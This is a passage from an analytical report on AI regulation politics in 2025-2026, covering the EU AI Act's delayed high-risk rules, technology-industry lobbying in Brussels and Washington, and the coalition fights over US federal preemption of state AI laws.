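The European elections of June 2024 moved the Parliament to the right, which presumably made simplification easier to pass, but the votes suggest the shift was not decisive. Patriots for Europe, a group further to the right than the ECR, also thought the text did too little. It tried to have the deal rejected and failed by 468 votes to 135. The Greens and The Left, who opposed reopening the Act, accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail". The law therefore passed with a majority from the centre, and governments in the Council had already agreed to the same delay. A larger right may have changed what the centre was willing to propose, but the final vote cannot show whether it did.

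Competitiveness policy fits the evidence better. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped steer the amendment through the Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. She was making Draghi's argument, which leaders had endorsed before Trump returned to office. Companies also lobbied for the delay. Concern about competitiveness explains why the Commission was looking for rules to cut, while the missing standards made the high-risk duties the easiest to postpone.

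The United States also put pressure on the EU. In August 2025 Trump threatened further tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. Five days after the omnibus proposal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in Brussels that the EU could get a deal on steel and aluminium tariffs if it took a more balanced approach to its digital rules. In *The Digital Omnibus*, Eva Simon of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe says the Commission's proposal accommodated the demands of the American government and of industry.

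However, the EU did not delay its rules for general-purpose models, where Washington had most to gain because most developers of the most capable models sold in Europe are American. The high-risk rules that it did postpone also apply to European banks, hospitals, employers and makers of medical devices. If tariffs had been the main reason for the amendment, the chapter on general-purpose models would have been the more obvious concession. American pressure could still affect how strictly the AI Office enforces that chapter, since officials can be lenient without asking the Parliament or the Council to change the law.

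## The influence of industry

Technology companies lobbied for lighter AI rules in Washington and Brussels, and in 2025 they got much of what they wanted. They had more money than either camp and met the officials in charge more often, and several of their former colleagues took senior White House posts. Industry influence is therefore an obvious explanation for the retreat, but money, meetings and appointments affect policy in different ways, and companies also failed to get several things they asked for.

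### Lobbying and election money

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, add up what organisations declare in the EU's public register of lobbying spending. According to their *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. The industry also had more full-time lobbyists in Brussels than the European Parliament has members (720). The number of lobbyists had risen from 699 to 890, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

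A later count, LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), covers only businesses and trade associations that declare at least €1 million in lobbying spending. The 23 in technology declared €73 million in total, more than those in finance, energy or chemicals. Meta declared over €10 million, the most of any company.

These totals are rough because organisations report their own figures. LobbyControl suspects some large organisations of declaring too little, and found at least 16 entries that looked implausibly high. The totals also cover lobbying on every digital law, so the share spent on the AI Act is unknown. However, MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reported that technology companies lobbied on AI more than on any other subject in the first half of 2025.

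American companies must disclose their total spending on federal lobbying, but not how much they spent on each subject, so figures for AI are estimates. In 2024 Politico reported that companies were spending "tens of millions of dollars" to block strict rules on advanced AI. Transformer counted thirty lobbyists working on AI for Meta alone.

Much larger sums went into elections. Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election, according to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026). This is hard to count as spending against AI safeguards, because his foundation had also been a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, and his other businesses depend heavily on government decisions. A clearer case is the political fund that the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed in August 2025,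 ahead of the midterms. It had pledges of tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". But by then Trump had revoked Biden's order and published the Action Plan.

No register gives a total for either camp, but a few grants show the scale. The Ford Foundation's 2023 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League came to about $440,000 a year, less than a twentieth of the annual lobbying spending Meta declares in Brussels. The Horizon Institute started with $2.9 million, about a quarter of Meta's figure. The ten American foundations that pledged more than $200 million in 2023 promised more than the industry spends on Brussels in a year, but their pledge covered work of every kind, and US tax law largely stops private foundations from paying for lobbying. Transformer acknowledged that safety groups were spending more on advocacy than before, though still far less than the technology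 giants.

Industry would probably have far outspent the two camps even if they had pooled their lobbying budgets. So if money decided the outcome, their rivalry made little difference.

### Meetings with officials

In the first half of 2025, large technology companies had 146 meetings with the European Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament, according to *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025). The imbalance between business and civil society was greatest among the people in charge of cutting rules. *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (The Good Lobby, 2026) reports that 13 commissioners involved in simplification held 84% of their 2025 meetings with business groups and 7.8% with civil society. Valdis Dombrovskis, one of the leaders of the simplification programme, had 184 meetings, 182 of them with business.

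The Commission also ran five workshops, which it called "reality checks", while drafting the Digital Omnibus. LobbyControl counted 114 companies and nine civil-society organisations among the 138 participants. According to a presentation from the Council of the EU, the Commission also held three public consultations and an open call for evidence, so other groups could submit their views in writing. But groups that only wrote in could not respond to what companies said in the workshops.

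Companies already had excellent access before the retreat. About two thirds of the meetings that members of the Parliament held on AI in 2023 were with industry, according to research cited by Transformer. Yet that December, the Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI Act, including binding rules for general-purpose models that many companies had opposed. Access later became more unequal, with non-governmental organisations' share of meetings with commissioners' private offices falling from 22% in Ursula von der Leyen's first term to 16% in her second. But this change was small compared with the change in policy. Access may better explain how companies got particular clauses into the omnibus than why the Commission wanted an omnibus at all.

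### From industry into government

In Washington, industry's influence came mainly through appointments. Goldman names three officials who led the push for fast development and minimal regulation: David Sacks, a technology investor; Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz; and Michael Kratsios, a former executive at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, co-hosted the event where Trump launched the Action Plan.

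These officials knew what investors thought without hearing it from lobbyists. But they held their posts because Trump won and chose them, so their influence was part of the change of government as well as a separate explanation for the policy retreat. Kratsios had also served in Trump's first administration, so he was not simply a recruit from industry. The officials' backgrounds help explain why the new government favoured speed, but are less useful for explaining its campaign against diversity policies, which few investors had made a priority in their submissions on AI.

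The evidence is thinner elsewhere. Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of corporate influence in 100 news articles and found ten cases of people moving between government and industry: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, officials still had a stake in a company while they held public office. These numbers do not show how common the practice is, because six of the cases came from 25 articles that the researchers had chosen for being about influence over regulation. Only four came from the other 75, which they had sampled more systematically from Reuters.

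Open Philanthropy had also used this route, paying for fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, though none of them had anything like Sacks's authority.

### What companies asked of the White House

The White House invited comments on its Action Plan between 6 February and 15 March 2025, so requests can be compared with results. The table uses submissions described by Carvão and colleagues, along with IAPP's *AI in every home*, which compares 755 organisations' comments with the final plan.

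| Request | Who made it | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money |
| Keep the AI Safety Institute's testing | Anthropic | Kept it, under the institute's new name |
| Require tests where there is evidence of critical security risks | Anthropic | Left testing voluntary |
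| Build on NIST's risk framework | Microsoft, IBM and many others | Kept the framework but ordered deletions on diversity and misinformation |
| Expand data centres and energy supply | Many organisations | Agreed, and went further on permits |
| Set limits on high-risk uses | Many organisations | Did nothing comparable |

The largest developers did well overall, but several of these matches may have nothing to do with their requests. On 23 January, before anyone had submitted a comment, Trump had already committed the government to AI dominance and to removing barriers. Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) observed that many commenters aligned their submissions with the administration's existing position.

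The deletions on diversity are even harder to attribute to industry. According to IAPP, only a few organisations had made "woke AI" a priority, yet the administration put it near the top of its own list. Many commenters had called the NIST framework workable and wanted the government to keep or expand it. The part of the plan most directly opposed to the rights agenda was therefore mostly the administration's own idea.

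Research on other regulations also gives reason for caution. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule's match with one group's wishes is not enough to establish capture. Some studies it reviews find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but computer analyses of large numbers of comments find at best weak links between what commenters request and what the rules contain.

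Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of similar length, businesses cited less evidence than universities, governments and civil-society groups did. Companies were evidently not overwhelming officials with technical studies in public, though the comments don't show what companies told officials in private.

### The campaign to pause the AI Act

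In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the AI Act's main duties for two years, for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Within days, a Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause or grace period, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August. But in November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties.

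American companies also pressed for a delay. Meta asked the Commission to pause implementation and enforcement of the Act. CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, and DigitalEurope, whose members include large American technology companies, wanted the high-risk rules to wait until at least 12 months after standards were available. The Commission's proposal also made the starting date for these rules depend on when the standards were ready.

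This resemblance is stronger evidence of industry influence than the delay itself. The Commission could have chosen a new fixed date, as the Parliament and the Council later did, but it used a formula close to the associations' own. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found similar resemblances in the wider Digital Omnibus. For instance, DigitalEurope had asked the Commission to abolish the registration of AI systems, and the Commission proposed doing so for systems whose makers had exempted themselves. Of the eight changes that the two groups traced, seven closely match technology companies' positions, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026).

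But anyone who wanted companies to have time to follow the late standards could have arrived at the same formula. In June, before the European companies published their letter, the Polish government had raised the idea of stopping the clock. Companies may have persuaded Poland too, but there is no public record of it.

Even a dated lobbying document can leave the cause of a policy change in doubt. In August 2025 Google sent the German government a proposed change to the EU's data-protection law that would have let companies refuse people's requests for their own data if answering took disproportionate effort. The German government went on to lobby for limits on such requests. The Commission then proposed to let companies refuse people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Both proposals changed the same paragraph to let companies refuse more requests, but on different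 grounds. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl treat this as a sign of Google's influence, which is plausible. To establish it, they would need evidence from inside the German government or the Commission, such as a draft that officials changed after reading Google's paper.

The same kind of evidence would settle the question about the AI Act, but no such record is public. Companies would deserve much of the credit for the delay if officials' messages from July to November 2025 showed that officials expected the standards on time until companies persuaded them otherwise, and less if the messages showed officials giving up on the standards bodies.

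The companies' failures are easier to interpret. They did not get a pause for general-purpose models, where Meta, Google and OpenAI had most at stake. The Parliament and the Council then reinstated, in a weaker form, the registration duty that DigitalEurope wanted to abolish. Industry seems to have had more influence on the Commission's draft than on the two bodies that could block it. Businesses other than large technology companies also had influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl think insurers were mainly responsible for the Commission's proposal to loosen data-protection rules on automated decisions, such as whether someone gets a loan.

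### Companies that wanted safeguards

In October 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta joined other companies, universities and non-profits in urging Congress to give the AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. They failed because a few Republican senators held out. If the largest developers had been able to get whatever they wanted, Congress would have written the institute into law before Trump took office.

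The companies had their own reasons to support the institute, since it had no power over them and its approval might have reassured customers. Their support therefore does not show that they would have accepted binding rules, but it does show that the institute did not lose its name and much of its original purpose simply because the industry ordered it.

Companies also wanted different policies. The Hill reported that their proposals for the Action Plan largely overlapped, while Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, stressed the disagreements. Both descriptions are fair. Most companies opposed heavy regulation, and many wanted one national standard. But Anthropic asked for strict export controls and for compulsory tests in some cases, while Meta opposed export controls on openly available models. IBM preferred voluntary assessments of high-risk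 systems to compulsory outside audits.

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) found a similar range of opinion in 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. The executives' views moved further apart after ChatGPT launched. An explanation based on "industry" therefore needs to specify which companies wanted a safeguard removed. Anthropic's efforts had achieved little by June 2026, when the administration forced it to withdraw its two newest models.

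### Whether companies exploited the division

Industry influence and the rivalry may also have worked together, if companies used the quarrel between the camps to weaken both. The usual example is Nick Clegg's advice, while at Meta, to put current problems before speculative ones. Transformer suspected that this advice was meant to encourage infighting among people who wanted regulation. The current problem Clegg named was detecting AI-generated content, rather than the discrimination and surveillance that most concern the rights camp.

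Nobody has produced a case in which a company used the distraction claim on an official who then dropped or weakened a rule for the same reason. Such a case would be needed to show that the claim changed a decision. The evidence would be stronger if the official cited critics from the rights camp, because the quarrel itself would then have made the company's argument more credible.

Transformer wrote that the tactic seemed to be working, citing Senator Todd Young's reluctance to constrain innovation. But that reluctance is unrelated to Clegg's argument that present harms deserve priority over future ones. If Clegg had convinced Young, the senator would have turned to rules on present harms.

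The claim is also hard to find in reporting on the industry. Birhane and colleagues identified 11 recurring arguments that companies and their allies used to justify their influence. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 of the 100 articles) and that it is needless red tape (15). None of the 11 pits present harms against future ones. Companies may argue differently in private, and the researchers had a separate category for playing down risks, which could include remarks like Clegg's. Still, Birhane runs a research group on the rights side that is very critical of the industry, and had no obvious reason to overlook such a tactic.

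Opponents of regulation could attack both camps directly, so they did not need to play one off against the other. In their submissions on the Action Plan, Andreessen Horowitz objected to rules "based on speculative fear", and another investor, True Ventures, called algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups". The first complaint was aimed at the kind of rule the catastrophic-risk agenda proposes, and the second at a standard demand of the rights agenda. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a related tactic of delaying regulation by repeatedly asking for more evidence. This works especially well against rules meant to prevent something that has not happened yet, whether or not anyone on the rights side supports the demand.

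The distraction claim also fits poorly with what governments did in 2025. Officials who followed Clegg's advice would have dropped the rules on speculative dangers and kept those on present harms. The American and British governments mostly did the reverse, and so did the drafters of the EU's code of practice. Meta was lobbying against the code at the time, and called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. If Meta used the distraction claim on the drafters, it did not persuade them.

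The Paris summit, with its banners against "science fiction", is the most likely exception. Mistral, which had close ties to Macron's circle, stood to gain from a summit focused on opportunity. But there is no record of Mistral or any other company asking the organisers to play down catastrophic risks, and the French government had its own reasons to want a summit that attracted investment.

Companies could also have benefited from the division without mentioning it, if it meant they faced only one camp at a time. Clegg's speeches are not enough to determine whether they did. That depends on whether companies found the two camps harder to defeat when they fought together.

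## Whether standing together helped or hurt

In June 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft backed a proposed ten-year ban on American states regulating AI. The rights and catastrophic-risk camps both opposed it, sometimes in the same letters, and on 1 July the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. This is the best example of the two camps winning together. But governors, parents' groups, unions and some of Trump's loudest supporters also opposed the plan, so the camps' cooperation may not be why it failed.

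### The ban on state AI laws

House Republicans put the plan into Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed on 22 May. The plan would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. This was a form of preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. The ban covered Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as well as any state law on the most capable models, so it threatened both agendas.

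A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes, but each part of it must directly affect the budget. Ted Cruz, by then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they did not regulate AI for ten years, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI*.

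Democrats held 47 of the 100 seats, so even if all of them voted to remove the ban, they would need four Republicans. By late June, four Republican senators were prominent opponents of the ban: Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. The vote was therefore close enough for a few more allies to matter.

### Who opposed it and what they did

Rights groups argued that the ban would leave people exposed to discrimination. On 12 June The Leadership Conference and more than 50 other groups warned senators that the ban could stop states from enforcing accuracy rules for facial recognition. They pointed out that six of the seven people the technology was known to have misidentified were Black. The signatories included the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union but no catastrophic-risk group.

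Two weeks later the camps did sign a letter together. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), sent to the Senate, had more than 100 signatories. They included The Leadership Conference, Access Now and the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), two groups that campaign on the risks of advanced AI, also signed. The letter warned of biased decisions about jobs and housing, and of AI that could help people attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. The signatories admitted that they would disagree about other parts of the bill, but wrote that on this one "we are united". Stix and Maas had proposed something similar in 2021, an agreement on what to do among people with different reasons for doing it.

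Child-safety groups had organised earlier. On 21 May Common Sense Media (2025) announced a letter from 77 organisations, which it had led with Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. Encode and ARI also helped organise an appeal from state legislators, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress, arguing that the ban would remove state protections without replacing them (Morrison Foerster, *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose 10-Year AI Regulation Ban*, 2025). The Teamsters union and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed the ban (The Markup, *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025).

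Republican senators found the opposition from Trump's own side harder to ignore. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other governors. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that they supported "American AI dominance" but refused to give up their states' power to protect citizens. On Steve Bannon's programme, the activist Mike Davis urged viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* adds that he texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral.

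The Alliance for Secure AI, a catastrophic-risk group, aimed its campaign at the same audience. It prepared advertisements for Fox News streaming and Newsmax to remind conservatives that their own politicians, including Cruz, had warned about AI "going rogue".

### The last weekend

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would shorten the ban from ten years to five and exempt rules on child safety and on the use of artists' likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a report that she also hoped Cruz would advance her bill on children's safety online. The deal did not protect state laws on discrimination or on the most capable models. Without her, the opponents could count on no more than 50 votes, and a tie would have kept the ban in the bill.

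That night LawAI, a legal research group that works on catastrophic risk, published an analysis arguing that the exemptions might not do what Blackburn wanted. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday. They told senators that Blackburn's state, Tennessee, could lose its protections for children and artists, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Bannon and Davis reportedly also called her office. By late Monday she had abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the ban.

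The near-unanimous vote to remove the ban makes the contest look more one-sided than it was. Even Cruz voted for removal once the ban was certain to fail. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, Mowshowitz repeats a claim by the policy analyst Neil Chilson that the vote let everyone save face. Thom Tillis, the only senator to vote against removal, was opposing every amendment on principle. The rest of the bill then passed by 51 to 50, so Republican leaders could not risk losing votes over a provision that divided their party.

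### How much the two camps' cooperation mattered

Most accounts credit the Republican dissenters with defeating the ban. Adam Thierer, who first proposed it, told AP that his own movement's hostility to big technology companies had been decisive. Mowshowitz wrote that all the important opposition came from Republicans, and that hardly anyone had mentioned catastrophic risk aloud. The rights groups had little influence over Republican senators, and most Democrats needed no persuading.

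The catastrophic-risk groups' contribution is easier to trace. Transformer wrote that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without Encode, ARI, LawAI and others. But they won her over with an argument about children and musicians. Transformer therefore counted the vote as a victory for opponents of the technology industry, and not particularly for AI safety. It judged that a ban covering only state laws on extreme risks would probably have passed.

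If that bet is right, the catastrophic-risk agenda benefited greatly from being threatened along with more popular causes. The same may be true of the rights agenda, since none of the four Republican dissenters had made algorithmic discrimination their cause. But each camp most needed the child-safety groups and the conservatives, who would have been on its side even if the two camps had refused to sign the same letter. The civil-rights groups' letter of 12 June shows they were ready to fight without the catastrophic-risk camp.

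The vote weakens one version of the rivalry argument, that hostility stopped the camps from defending each other's safeguards. Such hostility should have made cooperation difficult here too, but the camps signed a common text within weeks of the threat, only two years after their worst public quarrels. They may have found this easier because each was also defending its own laws, and nobody had offered one camp a deal at the other's expense.

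### The defence bill and Trump's order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when they considered adding a ban to the annual defence bill. More than 250 organisations objected (Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025)). Democratic senator Brian Schatz promised his party would block the bill if it contained the ban, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025). Congress left the ban out of the bill.

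Trump then bypassed Congress with a December 2025 order on a national AI framework. It directed officials to list state laws they objected to, so that the attorney general could challenge them in court. States that kept such laws could also lose broadband money. The coalition had twice stopped a ban in Congress, but it could not vote down an executive order, just as supporters of Biden's order could not vote to keep it when Trump revoked it. The order was still less powerful than a statute, because a president cannot cancel a state law by decree. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports free enterprise, concluded that overriding state AI laws would still take a compromise between the parties.

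The White House also proposed that Congress enact a framework that would have banned state AI laws and avoided new "open-ended" liability for harm to children. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it "Mad Max for the AI industry" in the group's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which tested the alliance harder than the earlier bans had. Those bans had offered neither camp anything in return, but this draft gave the catastrophic-risk agenda much of what it had sought since 2023 in exchange for a three-year override of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

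Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Government-licensed auditors would check the developers' work twice a year, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, would gain a basis in statute and $100 million a year, but its powers would lapse after three years.

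*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the most careful account of what the states would lose. Bullock works at LawAI and calls himself "an AI safety guy". The draft spares state laws on how people use AI, but he expects courts to consider a law's effect as well as its wording. In 2012, the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs as a rule for slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow the state to make. By the same reasoning, courts would probably strike down a state law that companies can obey only by changing how they train a model, even if it is written as a law about use.

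If hiring software scores women lower, a state could still require the employer to tell applicants about it. But a state law that made the vendor train the model differently would probably be void for three years. The table compares what each agenda stood to gain and lose.

| | Catastrophic-risk agenda | Rights agenda |
|---|---|---|
| **Gains** | Compulsory risk frameworks, audits and incident reports; a government testing centre with a legal basis | Little of its own, apart from research on AI's effects on workers |
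| **Losses** | State laws on the most capable models, and any stronger ones that states might pass during the three years | State rules on how developers train models, including California's on disclosing training data |

The catastrophic-risk groups mostly refused this exchange, which would have left the rights groups to object alone. Carson called the override a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In May the Future of Life Institute and Encode had already joined teachers, disability-rights advocates and child-safety groups in signing a letter against preemption organised by The Tech Oversight Project (2026).

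Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) also made an argument that both camps could use. It said that when an AI system does harm, the record of how its developer trained it may be the only evidence of what went wrong, so rules on development matter for civil rights, children's safety and workers as well as for catastrophic risks.

The catastrophic-risk camp had a reason besides solidarity to refuse the draft, which would also have replaced the camp's own state laws. Bullock thinks most of the camp would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had overridden only those laws. That version would not have harmed the rights agenda, so Bullock's view doesn't show whether the camp would have sacrificed that agenda for a better offer.

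Rights groups and unions opposed the draft too. More than 130 organisations asked Congress to reject it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The heads of two unions, representing teachers and flight attendants, gave it a "hard no". The draft also faced opposition on the right. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman, considered preemption a "non-starter" and that the industry group NetChoice disliked the audits.

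### Whether the coalition can make a deal

The reaction to the draft dismayed Anton Leicht, who had already argued in 2025 that the catastrophic-risk movement might need to distance itself from its allies. His July 2026 piece *The Flood* argued that the movement had bet on getting a better deal by waiting, and on the broad alliance that defeated the 2025 ban. In his view, that alliance was excellent at blocking bills but could not make concessions, because most of its members would never give up state laws in return for rules about catastrophic risk alone.

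Leicht was especially critical of ARI's advertisements, which linked preemption to civil-rights violations and school shootings but did not discuss what the draft would do for safety. He feared that they would teach politicians to avoid the subject. A member of Congress who cared about the most capable models, but disagreed with the coalition about privacy or copyright, might expect to be attacked in advertisements for proposing a law. He worried that the movement was beginning to act like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat". He conceded that the draft would probably have failed anyway.

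The coalition's members had already answered part of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation insisted that it would never reject a thoughtful federal law just for falling short of what it wanted. It objected to losing state laws. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) argued that Congress could pass the draft's good parts on their own merits "whenever it likes". That reply is weaker, because in 2024 Congress had failed to pass a much milder institute bill that overrode no state law.

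Leicht himself gives a stronger reply, which is about votes. Democrats are likely to lead any regulation of technology, and they cannot easily win elections or build majorities against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. Bullock, who wanted Congress to improve the draft, similarly argues that it would be politically foolish to override child-safety laws, which have powerful supporters, with a bill that contains no child-safety provisions.

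Some of the populists are also more interested in catastrophic risk than Leicht's account might suggest. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, signed a letter urging him to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before their release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Steinhauser signed too. The letter shows that some of the coalition's members can agree on a positive demand, and one stricter than anything in the Obernolte–Trahan draft. It does not show that they would give up state laws in return for federal testing and approval, which is the exchange Leicht has in mind.

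The rights camp also recognised the difficulty. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, said after the 2025 vote that the fight had created new "solidarities", but that agreeing on what to oppose was the easy part (AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*).

### What moves the public

Some evidence supports ARI's decision to campaign on children and violence instead of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to see which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

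Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. This forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can give everything a high score. Each person saw each message about three times on average, so the researchers could estimate its strength relative to the others.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third, with modest scores. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. They did best among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth out of six.

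The result fits the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which people who read about extinction came to think AI more capable of causing it. People can believe in a danger without wanting to call their senator about it. But Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people chose in a survey and did not check who later acted. Their results also only compare themes with each other, so a theme can come last and still motivate some people.

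The test supports an alliance between the catastrophic-risk camp and groups that work on jobs and children. It gives less support for one with the rights camp, because none of the six themes was discrimination or surveillance, and the closest theme, inequality, was among the weaker ones. Both camps may therefore need partners with popular causes, such as jobs and children, more than they need each other.

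### The midterm elections

In August 2025, ahead of the November 2026 elections, technology companies and investors pledged $200 million to two political funds, according to Woolf. One of the funds, Leading the Future, spent heavily in a Democratic primary in New York to defeat Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety laws. Public First, a network connected to ARI, also spent heavily to help him. Bores lost to the candidate who had been the favourite from the start. Leicht thought such contests were leading other politicians to say nothing about AI.

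Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the general election. If they are more likely than Republicans to regulate technology, the result favours the strategy of waiting that Leicht criticised. But Trump can still veto bills, and the new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

### Whether bundling made AI safety partisan

Some people draw the opposite lesson from the Biden years, that the catastrophic-risk agenda suffered because it was too close to the rights agenda. Biden put both agendas into one executive order, and his officials often used "safety", "fairness" and "equity" in the same documents. Republicans who objected to "fairness" and "equity" came to distrust "safety" too.

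Cruz's opening statement at the July 2024 committee meeting is the clearest example. He claimed that companies exaggerated the dangers of AI, placed former employees in government, and then applauded a new bureaucracy for protecting the public. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said this bureaucracy was supposed to prevent disinformation, bias, climate change and "the entire annihilation of the human race". Anyone who already thought talk of bias and disinformation was an excuse for censorship would now distrust warnings about biological weapons too.

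He went further in April 2025, when he demanded information from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works mainly on privacy. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he treated its membership of the AI Safety Institute's consortium as part of an effort to police speech. He also complained that it supported state laws on AI bias in order to prevent "catastrophic events", combining the two agendas in one accusation.

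Even conservatives who defended the states' right to regulate AI mixed up the two agendas. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, opposed the blanket ban in 2025 but wanted Congress to stop states from copying California and Colorado and imposing "doomer AI standards" on the country. Colorado's law addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. Kara Frederick, another conservative specialist in technology policy, said the term "AI safety" had been poisoned.

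Some people on the catastrophic-risk side had seen the danger of being associated with AI ethics, which many Americans regarded as left-wing. One piece of advice in the effective altruism movement was to keep a neutral distance from AI ethics without appearing to oppose it or compete with it for attention.

The strongest evidence for this argument is that Republicans accepted some work on catastrophic risk once officials had dropped the rights agenda. The Trump administration kept testing models for weapons risks under a new name, and in 2026 it sought early access to the most capable ones. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, warnings about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. So perhaps the catastrophic-risk camp could have won Republican sponsors in 2023 by presenting its agenda purely as defence, and secured a statute before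 the election. If so, the camps' mistake was to let governments combine their agendas, and a closer alliance would have made the losses worse.

### What separation would have saved

Cases in which the agendas were already separate count against the argument that standing together hurt. SB 1047, the California bill of 2024, covered only a narrow class of advanced models and contained no rules on bias. Large parts of the technology industry still fought it "with all their might", according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. Gavin Newsom, a Democratic governor with no objection to civil-rights laws, vetoed it.

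Britain separated the agendas more thoroughly when it dropped bias as a subject for its AI institute, but Labour had still not delivered its promised law on the most advanced models, as Ritchie and colleagues noted. Presenting the institute's model testing as security work had protected the institute but had not led to duties for AI developers.

Separating the two agendas would not have answered all of Cruz's objections. In the statement in which he mocked worries about bias, he also said that the existential dangers of AI were all theoretical, that regulation would protect large companies from competition, and that China would benefit. He could have made the same objections to a bill that covered only biological weapons and loss of control. But he accepted that government could act on some risks, such as weaknesses in cybersecurity, so a narrow bill on testing might have had a better chance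 with him than one that imposed duties on developers.

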